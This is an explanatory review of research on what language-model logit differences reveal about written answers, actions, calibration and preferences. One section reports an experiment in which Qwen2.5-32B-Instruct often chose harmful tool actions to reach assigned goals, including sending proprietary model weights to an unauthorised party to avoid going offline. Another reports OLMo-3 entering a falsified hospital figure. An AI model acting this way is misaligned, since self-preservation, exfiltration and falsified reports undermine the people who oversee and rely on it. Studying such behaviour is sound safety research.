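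Raj's sycophancy result could fit either view. A vector for sycophancy should make replies more sycophantic on every kind of prompt. A vector that only strengthens the leading answer should make replies more sycophantic where sycophantic replies were already more common and less sycophantic elsewhere, which could still raise average sycophancy. Nobody has yet distinguished between these possibilities in free text. A researcher could do so by sampling many unsteered replies to each prompt, grouping the prompts by which kind of reply was more common, and measuring the effect of steering in each group.

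## Do logit differences predict what a model writes and does?

Steering could raise the logit of a refusing option without making a model refuse more often in its own words. Even without steering, a model's logits can favour a different answer from the one it writes. A logit difference predicts a reply well when the model is about to write one of the two candidate answers, and it predicts an action well when the model acts immediately after choosing between the same two options. It predicts less well when the model answers in its own words, has to find the relevant facts, or reasons first.

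### Replies that begin with something else

Comparing only the first-token logits of the answer letters yields an answer to a multiple-choice question even if the model's reply opens with "Sure", a repeated "Answer:" or a refusal. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter, then compared this first-token answer with the one in the full reply.

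| Model | The two answers differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma 7B seemed to do little better than guessing when its answers were read from the first token. Its responses usually began with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading that token instead made its answers slightly more stable when the question changed in small ways, but the written answers were still more stable.

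Refusals are a bigger problem for questions about values. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 survey questions on public issues to six models. Llama 2 7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer up to 66 per cent of the time, partly because it often refused. It also refused every question in the MMLU section on moral scenarios, so none of its first-token answers there appeared in its written responses.

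### Newer models and prefilled answers

Prefilling the start of the reply closes much of this gap. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* used the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". With it, the share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter rose from 9.5 to 99.3 per cent. For Phi-4, it rose only from 10.7 to 41.2 per cent, so researchers still need to check how much probability falls on tokens other than the valid letters after prefilling.

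Without prefilling, comparing only the letters' probabilities gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 63.1 per cent, although the model would have begun its answer with a letter on fewer than one question in ten. Prefilling raised accuracy to 68.4 per cent. Prefilling had a less consistent effect on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices, where accuracy rose from 87.0 to 93.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 77.5 to 64.3 per cent in Gemma 7B.

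Prefilled answers were often as accurate as open-ended ones, or more so. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual questions, so this doesn't show that the model would have written the same answers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* tested this more directly on survey questions with fixed options, and found that first-token probabilities closely tracked how often each answer appeared when answers were generated repeatedly. Newer models also follow the format better. In *Principled Under Pressure*, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had to reply with only a letter, and all but about three of 10,240 replies gave an identifiable choice.

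The gap is therefore small when a model follows instructions and has to pick a listed option. Prefilling can't show what the model would have done without it, because a model that would have refused has to complete an answer that the prefill has started. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes another remedy, restricting the model to the tokens of the listed options. This guarantees a valid answer but has the same limitation.

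### Forced and open answers about values

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how ten models respond to the Political Compass Test when they aren't told to pick one of its options. The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". No model gave a valid answer to more than 76 per cent of the propositions, and four never gave one. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued for both sides.

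They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about each proposition, for example in a blog post, and told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the multiple-choice format must have favoured agreement, the writing task must have favoured disagreement, or both.

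It isn't clear which set of answers is closer to the models' views, if they have any. The written answers were unstable too. When Röttger and colleagues varied the writing task, GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 of the propositions in some versions and disagreed with them in others, and Mistral did the same with 10. The researchers recommend testing models in the way people will use them and limiting claims to that setting.

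These results come from older models and compare forced answers with essays, without using logits. They show a gap between the two that better first-token readings can't close, because a logit difference could predict the forced answer perfectly and still mispredict the essay.

### From a letter to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's logits with its actions on the same choices. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts in which the model can achieve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In one, the model must send proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider to achieve its goal of avoiding going offline for ten minutes. Option A might be to send the weights, and option B to refuse and go offline.

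Their logit margin is the logit of the harmful option's label minus the logit of the refusal's label. They averaged it over five wordings of the question, each with the options in both orders.

The margins depended on the stakes in a sensible way. In separate forced choices, the model compared goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. (Whether such scores amount to utilities is a further question.) Jaipersaud and Creager then fitted a simple formula, in which a, b and c are constants:

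margin ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

On conflicts left out of the fitting, the formula explained 55.8 per cent of the variation in margins, compared with 23.4 per cent for importance alone and 30.2 per cent for severity alone. This is impressive because the formula has only three constants and the scores came from questions that never paired a goal with a harm.

To connect the margin with behaviour, they had the model choose a letter and then act by calling one of two tools. One tool carried out the harm and the other declined it. A harmful action can follow either letter, so its probability has two parts:

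P(harmful action) = (1 − w) × q0 + w × q1

Here w is the probability that the model chooses the harmful letter, which is calculated directly from the margin. The probability of a harmful action is q0 after the refusal letter and q1 after the harmful letter. A model that strongly favours one letter would hardly ever write the other, so Jaipersaud and Creager inserted each letter into the transcript as if the model had written it.

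After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses, or 98.5 per cent. After the refusal letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520, or 2.8 per cent. With adjustments for the layout of the prompts, q1 is 0.981 and q0 is 0.034, which gives:

P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w

At the sampling temperature of 0.7, a margin of +1 gives a w of 0.81 and a probability of harmful action of 0.80. In this setting, the logits predict the action almost perfectly.

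However, the setting is narrow. The two tools repeated the two options, and the letter was still in the transcript when the model acted. The action also followed the letter whether or not the model would have chosen that letter. Once the letter was known, adding the margin and the kinds of goal and harm hardly improved the prediction of the action. So the result mainly shows that the model acted consistently with an answer already in the transcript. It is weaker evidence that the preference behind the margin would guide an action if the model had not written a letter first.

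### The same conflicts in a story and a mailbox

Jaipersaud and Creager then wrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and measured the margins again:

margin in the story ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × original margin

An original margin of +5 (strongly favouring harm) becomes about −2 (favouring refusal) in the story. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.69, so the short questions predicted fairly well which conflicts were riskier, but they were a poor guide to which side the model would take.

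The form of the answer mattered as well. An AI judge classified each response as harmful, as a refusal or as neither, for example when the model asked someone else to decide. The rate of harmful actions is then a product:

harmful rate = share that settle the conflict × harmful share of those

A response settles the conflict if it is either harmful or a refusal. In the mailbox versions, the model used tools to work through a simulated inbox over several turns.

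| Setting | Settle the conflict | Harmful share of those | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, forced choice | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Story, free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Story, tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, facts and harmful action stated | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, only the facts stated | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, facts to be found | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

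Of the three story formats, the forced choice gave the lowest harmful rate, and the tool call gave nearly double that rate. In the story about the model weights, the harmful letter had a probability below 0.001 in every version of the prompt, yet all ten free-text answers and all ten tool calls were harmful. The wording may explain part of this difference. The forced choice described the action as a transfer "to an unauthorized outside party", whereas one free-text answer proposed sending a "checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel. The story said that no external reviewer was authorised to receive the bundle, but the model had to connect the two facts by itself.

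That can't explain the rise from free text to tool calls, since neither format's closing instruction named the harm. But the tool prompt also contained a technical note about how an attempt at the "target-harm" would count, so the two formats differed in more than the use of tools.

Of the mailbox runs, 84 per cent ended without either the harmful action or a refusal, so the rate of 0.028 would look misleadingly reassuring in a safety test that reported nothing else. Compared with the version that stated everything, the share of runs that ended in one or the other fell by a factor of almost five, and the harmful share of those runs fell by a factor of more than three. The second fall may not hold for other goals and harms. The judge's labels are also uncertain. One of the two researchers labelled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 25.

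These results come from one model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. The two factors are still worth separating in any model, because a logit difference between harm and refusal can at best predict which of them the model will choose once it faces the choice. It contains no information about whether the model will get that far.

### Quick actions and considered judgments

Time to reason also affected whether the models in *Principled Under Pressure* acted on their own judgments. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and Dana, an administrator, will keep her job if the reported figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report the true figure. But when it played Dana and had to answer immediately with a letter, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

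In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, OLMo-3 usually chose an action it had judged wrong. Three of the five instruction-tuned models showed no such gap between judgment and action. The models reasoned before judging but not before acting, so the comparison is not quite even. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back toward their judgments. An unrelated task of the same length had less effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered. A logit difference at the first token could therefore correctly predict the answer a model gives immediately but be wrong about the answer it gives after reasoning.

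Reasoning did not always make the action kinder. When following a written rule would harm someone who was not present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 toward following it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can skip this step by closing the reasoning section immediately and reading the logits of the possible answers. How well these logits predict the answer the model gives after reasoning depends on the task.

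In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. The researchers also collected an answer before any reasoning. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer never changed, from the lowest to the highest result.

| Task | Answer never changed |
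|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% |
| Answering with a number | 8–31% |

These figures understate how well the first answer predicts the last, because they count an answer that changed briefly and then changed back as a change. For arithmetic, though, the early answer is of little use. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after the first step of school maths problems. At that point, the models had the right answer to fewer than 5 per cent of the problems they eventually solved.

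Moral verdicts seem to change much less. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five frontier models with reasoning switched off (or at its minimum) and then on. The verdict changed on 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly found that models' decisions to comply or refuse stayed the same on 70 to 97 per cent of prompts.

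Madur's figures probably make reasoning look less important than it can be. All five models already agreed on 79 of the scenarios, which means many of the questions were easy. Claude wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so it had little opportunity to change its verdict. Reasoning may also reduce sensitivity to irrelevant details. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdicts varied with people's demographic details in three of ten sets of scenarios, compared with one of ten when it reasoned. A difference of two sets is only weak evidence that a shift between framings might shrink once a model reasons.

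Some decisions are present inside the model before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that could sometimes predict, before a model wrote its first reasoning token, whether it would call a tool. Steering along the direction they found reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, so the early signal influenced the decisions.

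*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe scored at most 0.68 at predicting the decision, where guessing scores 0.5. This was hardly better than predicting it from the text of the prompt. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), models usually went from no clear answer to their final one within a single sentence of reasoning. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 per cent. A logit difference measured halfway through could therefore come after Gemma had settled on its answer but before GPT-OSS had. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the answer probabilities after every tenth of the reasoning, so it doesn't rely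 on a single position.

### Reading the answer after the reasoning

Once a model has written its reasoning, that text becomes part of the prompt and may almost determine the answer. *MoReBench* (2025) replaced models' reasoning about moral dilemmas with human experts' reasoning. The models changed their original choice in 1.3 to 9.3 per cent of cases when the experts argued for it, and in 80.7 to 92.3 per cent when the experts argued against it. A logit difference measured after the reasoning mostly reflects which action the reasoning supports, much as Qwen's tool calls followed whichever letter was in the transcript.

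The logit difference is also likely to be very large. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that process both images and text answered a question, reasoned further and answered again. After one round, the answers had log probabilities close to zero, which means probabilities close to one.

Probes have a similar weakness. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe predicted the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but with 85.7 per cent accuracy one token before. A strong signal just before an answer may therefore show only which word comes next.

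Even a correct reading after the reasoning describes only one of the many lines of reasoning the model could have written. The probability that the model will say "Yes" is an average over all of them:

P(Yes) = average of P(Yes | reasoning) over the reasoning the model might write

Suppose six in ten lines of reasoning lead to a logit difference of +10 in favour of "Yes", and the other four lead to −10. Each logit difference alone makes the answer look almost certain. Averaging the probabilities gives the right forecast, 0.60. Converting the average logit difference of +2 to a probability gives 0.88, which is far too high, as with averages over items. The researcher therefore has to sample the reasoning many times and average the probabilities, and counting the written answers in those samples would work almost as well.

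An experiment on framing also needs the model to generate new reasoning under each framing. If the researcher pasted the same reasoning into both the sympathetic and the condemning prompts, the answers would probably follow that reasoning, and the framing would seem to have no effect.

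## Is a larger logit difference a sign of greater or calibrated confidence?

A logit difference measures only how likely a model is to produce one answer rather than another. A difference of +10 between "Yes" and "No", for example, gives "Yes" a two-answer probability of 0.99995. Calling the model "very confident" on that basis is ambiguous, because "confidence" can mean the probability that a model produces an answer, the certainty it states when asked, or a probability that matches how often its answers are right. A model could write "Yes" almost every time, put its certainty at 60 per cent and be right on half the questions.

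Within one model and one prompt format, an answer with a larger logit difference is usually more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on the model, and researchers have to measure it on questions with known answers.

### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if its answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

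calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × |share right − average confidence|)

Here are 100 invented answers to yes-or-no questions. The lead is the logit of the chosen answer minus that of the other.

| Lead | Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
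| 3.9 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.090 |

The groups' contributions add up to a calibration error of 0.145, and the model is overconfident in every group. A lead of 3.9 implies that 98 per cent of the answers are right, but only 80 per cent are, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4. Answers with larger leads are still right more often.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can reach an error of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model in the table is right on 68 of 100 questions, so a constant confidence of 0.68 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify the 32 wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer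 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.65 for the confidences in the table and 0.5 for the constant.

### The same ranking on a different scale

Raising the temperature to 2 halves every logit difference but doesn't change the order of the answers or the order of the questions from least to most confident. Halving the leads in the table would change the three confidences to 0.53, 0.63 and 0.88. The calibration error would fall from 0.145 to about 0.05, while accuracy and AUROC would not change.

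The size of a logit difference does not correspond to a fixed probability that the answer is right. A difference of 4 in one model may go with the same accuracy as a difference of 2 in another. The two differences can still be compared as the log odds of writing one answer rather than the other.

Researchers use this freedom of scale to repair calibration by choosing the temperature that brings confidence closest to accuracy on questions with known answers. *BaseCal* (2026) instead chooses the temperature that makes an instruction-tuned model's probabilities match those of its base model, which requires no answer key. With either method, a single temperature moves all confidences toward an even split or all of them away from it, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

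### Neurons that rescale every logit

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons act much like a temperature setting that changes from one token to the next. These neurons have large output weights, but their output points in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this. The output makes the final vector longer without favouring any token. The final normalisation then divides by that greater length, which shrinks all the logit differences together. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

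The neurons seem to serve as a hedge against confident errors. When a passage repeats, a model can predict the next token with great confidence, but this leads to a high loss if the repetition breaks off. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they kept the activity of one of these neurons from rising above its usual level during the repeat, the entropy of the output (a measure of how widely the probabilities spread) fell by up to 70 per cent.

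Baroni and colleagues found that these confidence neurons stopped mattering in GPT-2 Medium once its normalisation used a fixed divisor. That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, and less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.034 compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, but the confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that the lost neurons explain only part of the rise in confidence.

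In a framing experiment, these neurons could shift the logit difference without changing what the model favours. Suppose a sympathetic story activates them more strongly than a condemning one, and a logit difference of −6 shrinks to −3. The result looks like a shift of 3 logits toward "Yes", although only the scale has changed. Recording the divisor under both framings would reveal this. Rescaling can't change the sign of the difference, so a changed verdict needs another explanation.

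Stolfo and colleagues describe a second kind, token frequency neurons, which can change the sign of a logit difference. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to be closer to general word frequencies. A bias toward the more common of "Yes" and "No" may therefore grow with uncertainty. If so, it would not cancel between two framings when the model is more certain under one than the other.

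### Models that cap their logits

Google's Gemma 2 models limit how large a logit can be. As *Gemma 2* (2024) explains, the last step replaces each logit with:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(raw logit / 30)

The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens toward −1 and 1, so every capped logit lies between −30 and 30. Two invented prompts show the effect:

| Raw Yes | Raw No | Raw difference | Capped Yes | Capped No | Capped difference |
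|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 9.65 | 3.98 | 5.67 |
| 42 | 34 | 8 | 26.56 | 24.36 | 2.20 |

Unlike a temperature, the cap can change which of two prompts has the larger logit difference, as it does here, though it never changes which answer has the higher logit on a prompt. The model computes its probabilities from the capped logits, so only the capped difference equals the log-odds. The baseline of the raw logits also matters, because adding 30 to both would push them into the flat part of the curve, where the cap shrinks their difference.

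Gemma 2 often operates in this flat part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched the model's final state between pairs of prompts. Halfway between the two states, the raw logits of the answers were typically about 42 from zero, or 1.4 times the cap. There, a small change in a raw logit changes the capped logit by only about 22 per cent as much. A formula that predicted the largest effect of patching a single direction was typically off by 28 per cent in Gemma 2, compared with 2 to 6 per cent in the thirteen other models, which have no cap. Removing the cap made Gemma 2 behave much more like the other models.

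The three Gemma 2 models in *Decoded but Unused* had average framing shifts of 5 to 14 logits, while the larger Qwen models reached almost 18. Gemma 2's logit cap may account for some of that gap.

### What post-training does to calibration

The usual account of calibration in language models, which goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's report on GPT-4, is that base models' probabilities match their accuracy fairly well and later training makes the match worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested newer models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They measured the probabilities that six base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave to the answer letters on MMLU, and ran the tuned versions with and without a chat template.

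| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | Calibration error, base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
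| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration appears even without the chat template, so it comes mainly from the training rather than the prompt format. The most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version has an accuracy of 0.581. If it gave its chosen letter a probability of 1 on every question, its calibration error would be 1 − 0.581, or 0.419, which is almost exactly the measured error. A very large lead from this model is therefore almost useless as a sign that a particular answer is right, unless differences in the size of its leads still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

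Konrad and colleagues used the same pair of models for their framing experiment. Since the tuned version gives much more extreme probabilities, part of its 12-logit shift may reflect a larger logit scale. But scale alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with the base model, whose average shift was at most about 0.16 and would have to grow 76-fold to reach 12.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation for the loss of calibration. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If an answer is right 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.61 for a model that gives it a probability of 0.70 and 1.39 for one that gives it 0.99. The penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches how often the answer is right. Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same penalty. Direct preference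 optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, doesn't reward accurate probabilities in this way. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, the version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the version with instruction tuning alone were better calibrated.

That comparison covers a single model family, and *BaseCal* cites evidence that instruction tuning also causes overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a different cause. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right can expect a higher score if it guesses.

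Reasoning can damage calibration even without post-training. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first. A logit difference measured after a chain of reasoning is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, because the written reasoning nearly determines the answer and may lead to the wrong one.

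### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also state its confidence, for example as a percentage. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence is better calibrated than the probability of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the disagreement comes partly from how researchers measure the token probability. They had five instruction-tuned models answer questions from four collections and state how likely each answer was to be right. They then kept the answers and stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the same answer tokens after different prompts.

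| Measure of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token probability after a bare question, but a lower AUROC than the token probability after the original prompt. The average calibration error was nearly the same with both prompts, but the errors were in opposite directions. The token probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question, mostly below the models' accuracy, and 0.73 after the original prompt, always above it. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which kind of confidence had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and collection.

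Most of the difference came from the instruction. A model that receives a bare question may be about to write a full sentence, which would make a two-word answer improbable whether it is right or wrong. The effect was much smaller when the models chose a letter from listed options, and in that setting the measure with the better AUROC never changed. This is reassuring for logit differences, which usually compare listed answers. But the calibration comparison still changed substantially for one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, so a forced choice doesn't remove the problem.

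The result can also depend on how researchers score the measures. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared them on four classification tasks in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. When asked to rate its confidence on film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95 per cent. Researchers compute one common score by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remain. Eight values allow only a few cuts, so the score depends on how the analyst fills the gaps between them. With straight lines drawn across the gaps, stated confidence scored 0.758 and the token probability 0.723. When only the actual cuts were used, stated confidence fell to 0.713, below the token probability, which still scored 0.723.

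Merdjanovska and colleagues got the best result, a score of 0.736, by combining the two. They weighted each digit the model could have written in its rating by that digit's probability, which increased the number of distinct values from eight to at least 630.

### Stated confidence is more than a report of the logits

A model's stated confidence seems to reflect more than the probability of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Six measures based on the answer's log probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while a linear probe on the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38 per cent.

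They then intervened on that activity. Copying it from an answer with low confidence into a run with high confidence lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token, where one would read a logit difference, did not change the rating. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer after writing it, and to use the result when later prompted for a rating. Similar experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B also pointed to the position just after the answer.

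This separate evaluation did not make the ratings better at detecting errors. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang also found that when they supplied the answers, models gave a right answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. In 68 per cent of pairs, the wrong answer got at least as much confidence as the right one. Using a different accepted spelling of a right answer changed the rating by 0.114, about twice the gap between right and wrong answers.

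A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the probability that the model called the answer true was 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. Ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high", rose by 27 points.

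Models that reason before answering can also be overconfident. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled answers to maths problems from three such models, and fewer than 5 per cent of the answers came with a stated confidence below 0.5. Even wrong answers often came with high confidence. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. Its accuracy fell by 39 per cent from an easier set of problems to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 10 per cent.

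### What could a moral verdict be calibrated to?

All these studies needed a label that marks each answer as right or wrong. A disputed moral question has no such label, so a model's calibration on it is undefined until a researcher chooses an outcome to check against. Human agreement is an obvious choice, but it could mean either the share of people who give an answer or the answer most people give. Suppose 60 per cent of people call an act justified. A model meant to match that share should give "Yes" a probability of 0.60, which is a logit difference of 0.41. A model meant to predict the majority's answer should give "Yes" a probability near 1 if the prediction is well supported. A logit difference of 5 would therefore be far too large for matching the share but reasonable for predicting the majority.

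Very large differences are hard to justify on either reading. The tuned Gemma model's logit difference averaged about −12 under the condemning framing. On a single dilemma, a difference of −12 would match the share of people only if about six in a million called the act justified. As a prediction of the majority view, it would imply roughly one mistake in 160,000 dilemmas, and a hundred dilemmas are too few to test that.

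Calibration to human agreement also allows a model's logit difference to shift between framings, because people's answers shift too. Sauter and Schirmer's participants became 8 to 12 percentage points more willing to break a rule when a scenario gave them a further reason or a more vivid description. If opinion is almost evenly divided, a 12-point rise from 44 to 56 per cent is a shift of 0.48 logits. A model would have to shift by the same amount to match opinion under both framings, so one that did not shift would be miscalibrated. Matching opinion would still not show that the model's verdict is right, since the people surveyed may be wrong.

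A temperature that calibrates a model on factual questions may not calibrate its moral verdicts. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another, even for the same answers to the same questions. Moving from trivia to moral dilemmas changes much more than the prompt, so researchers would need to test the correction separately against whatever moral outcome they have chosen.

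## Does a logit difference reveal a preference or a belief?

A model whose probabilities matched public opinion on a moral question could forecast people's answers well without having a view of its own. A lean toward "Yes" on one prompt is therefore not enough to show that the model has a view. A preference should stay the same when the prompt is reworded, fit with the model's other preferences and guide what the model does. A belief should also respond to evidence and cohere with related beliefs. Many models rank options consistently enough to meet some of the criteria for preferences, but the case that they have beliefs is weaker.

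### From choices to utilities

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to check whether preferences fit together. It gives each option one number, its utility, written u:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

The log-odds of choosing A over B are therefore u(A) − u(B). In a forced choice without response bias, the logit difference between the two labels should equal this utility difference.

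Suppose A beats B by 1 logit and B beats C by 2. If one set of utilities lies behind both choices, A should beat C by 1 + 2 = 3. The actual comparison of A with C might give any of these results:

| Lead of A over C | Probability of choosing A | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | One set of utilities fits exactly |
| +1 | 0.73 | The ranking is consistent, but the sizes of the leads are not |
| −1 | 0.27 | The choices form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

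Response bias can make consistent preferences look inconsistent. Suppose a model favours A over B by 1 logit, B over C by 2, and A over C by 3, which is the sum of the first two leads. If the option listed first always gains 2 logits, listing the favoured option first changes the leads to 3, 4 and 5, which no longer add up. Averaging each lead over both orders restores the original values.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that the link between logits and utilities is mathematically exact. Softmax gives the same probabilities as a chooser who adds a certain kind of random noise to each logit and picks the highest total. Economists use this model to infer people's hidden utilities from their choices, whereas anyone can read an open model's logits directly. But the equivalence holds for every token, including "are" after "The keys to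 the cabinet", which nobody would call a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the logits behave like utilities.

Twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. All of them favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their rankings were consistent in 86 to 100 per cent of the sets of three investments that could reveal a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the seven open models, a simple utility formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in logit differences, after correction for position.

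The sizes of the differences were less stable when the menu changed. Adding a third investment worse than both originals should not affect the choice between them, but it had a large effect in Gemma 4 31B, whose average score was 0.122 on a scale where 1 means no change. For a single comparison, that score corresponds to a change of 2.7 logits. When both options were the same investment, Qwen3 14B's average score for treating them equally was 0.001, which would correspond to a logit difference of 7.6. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. The sign of a logit difference is therefore better evidence of a preference than its size.

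### The case for real preferences

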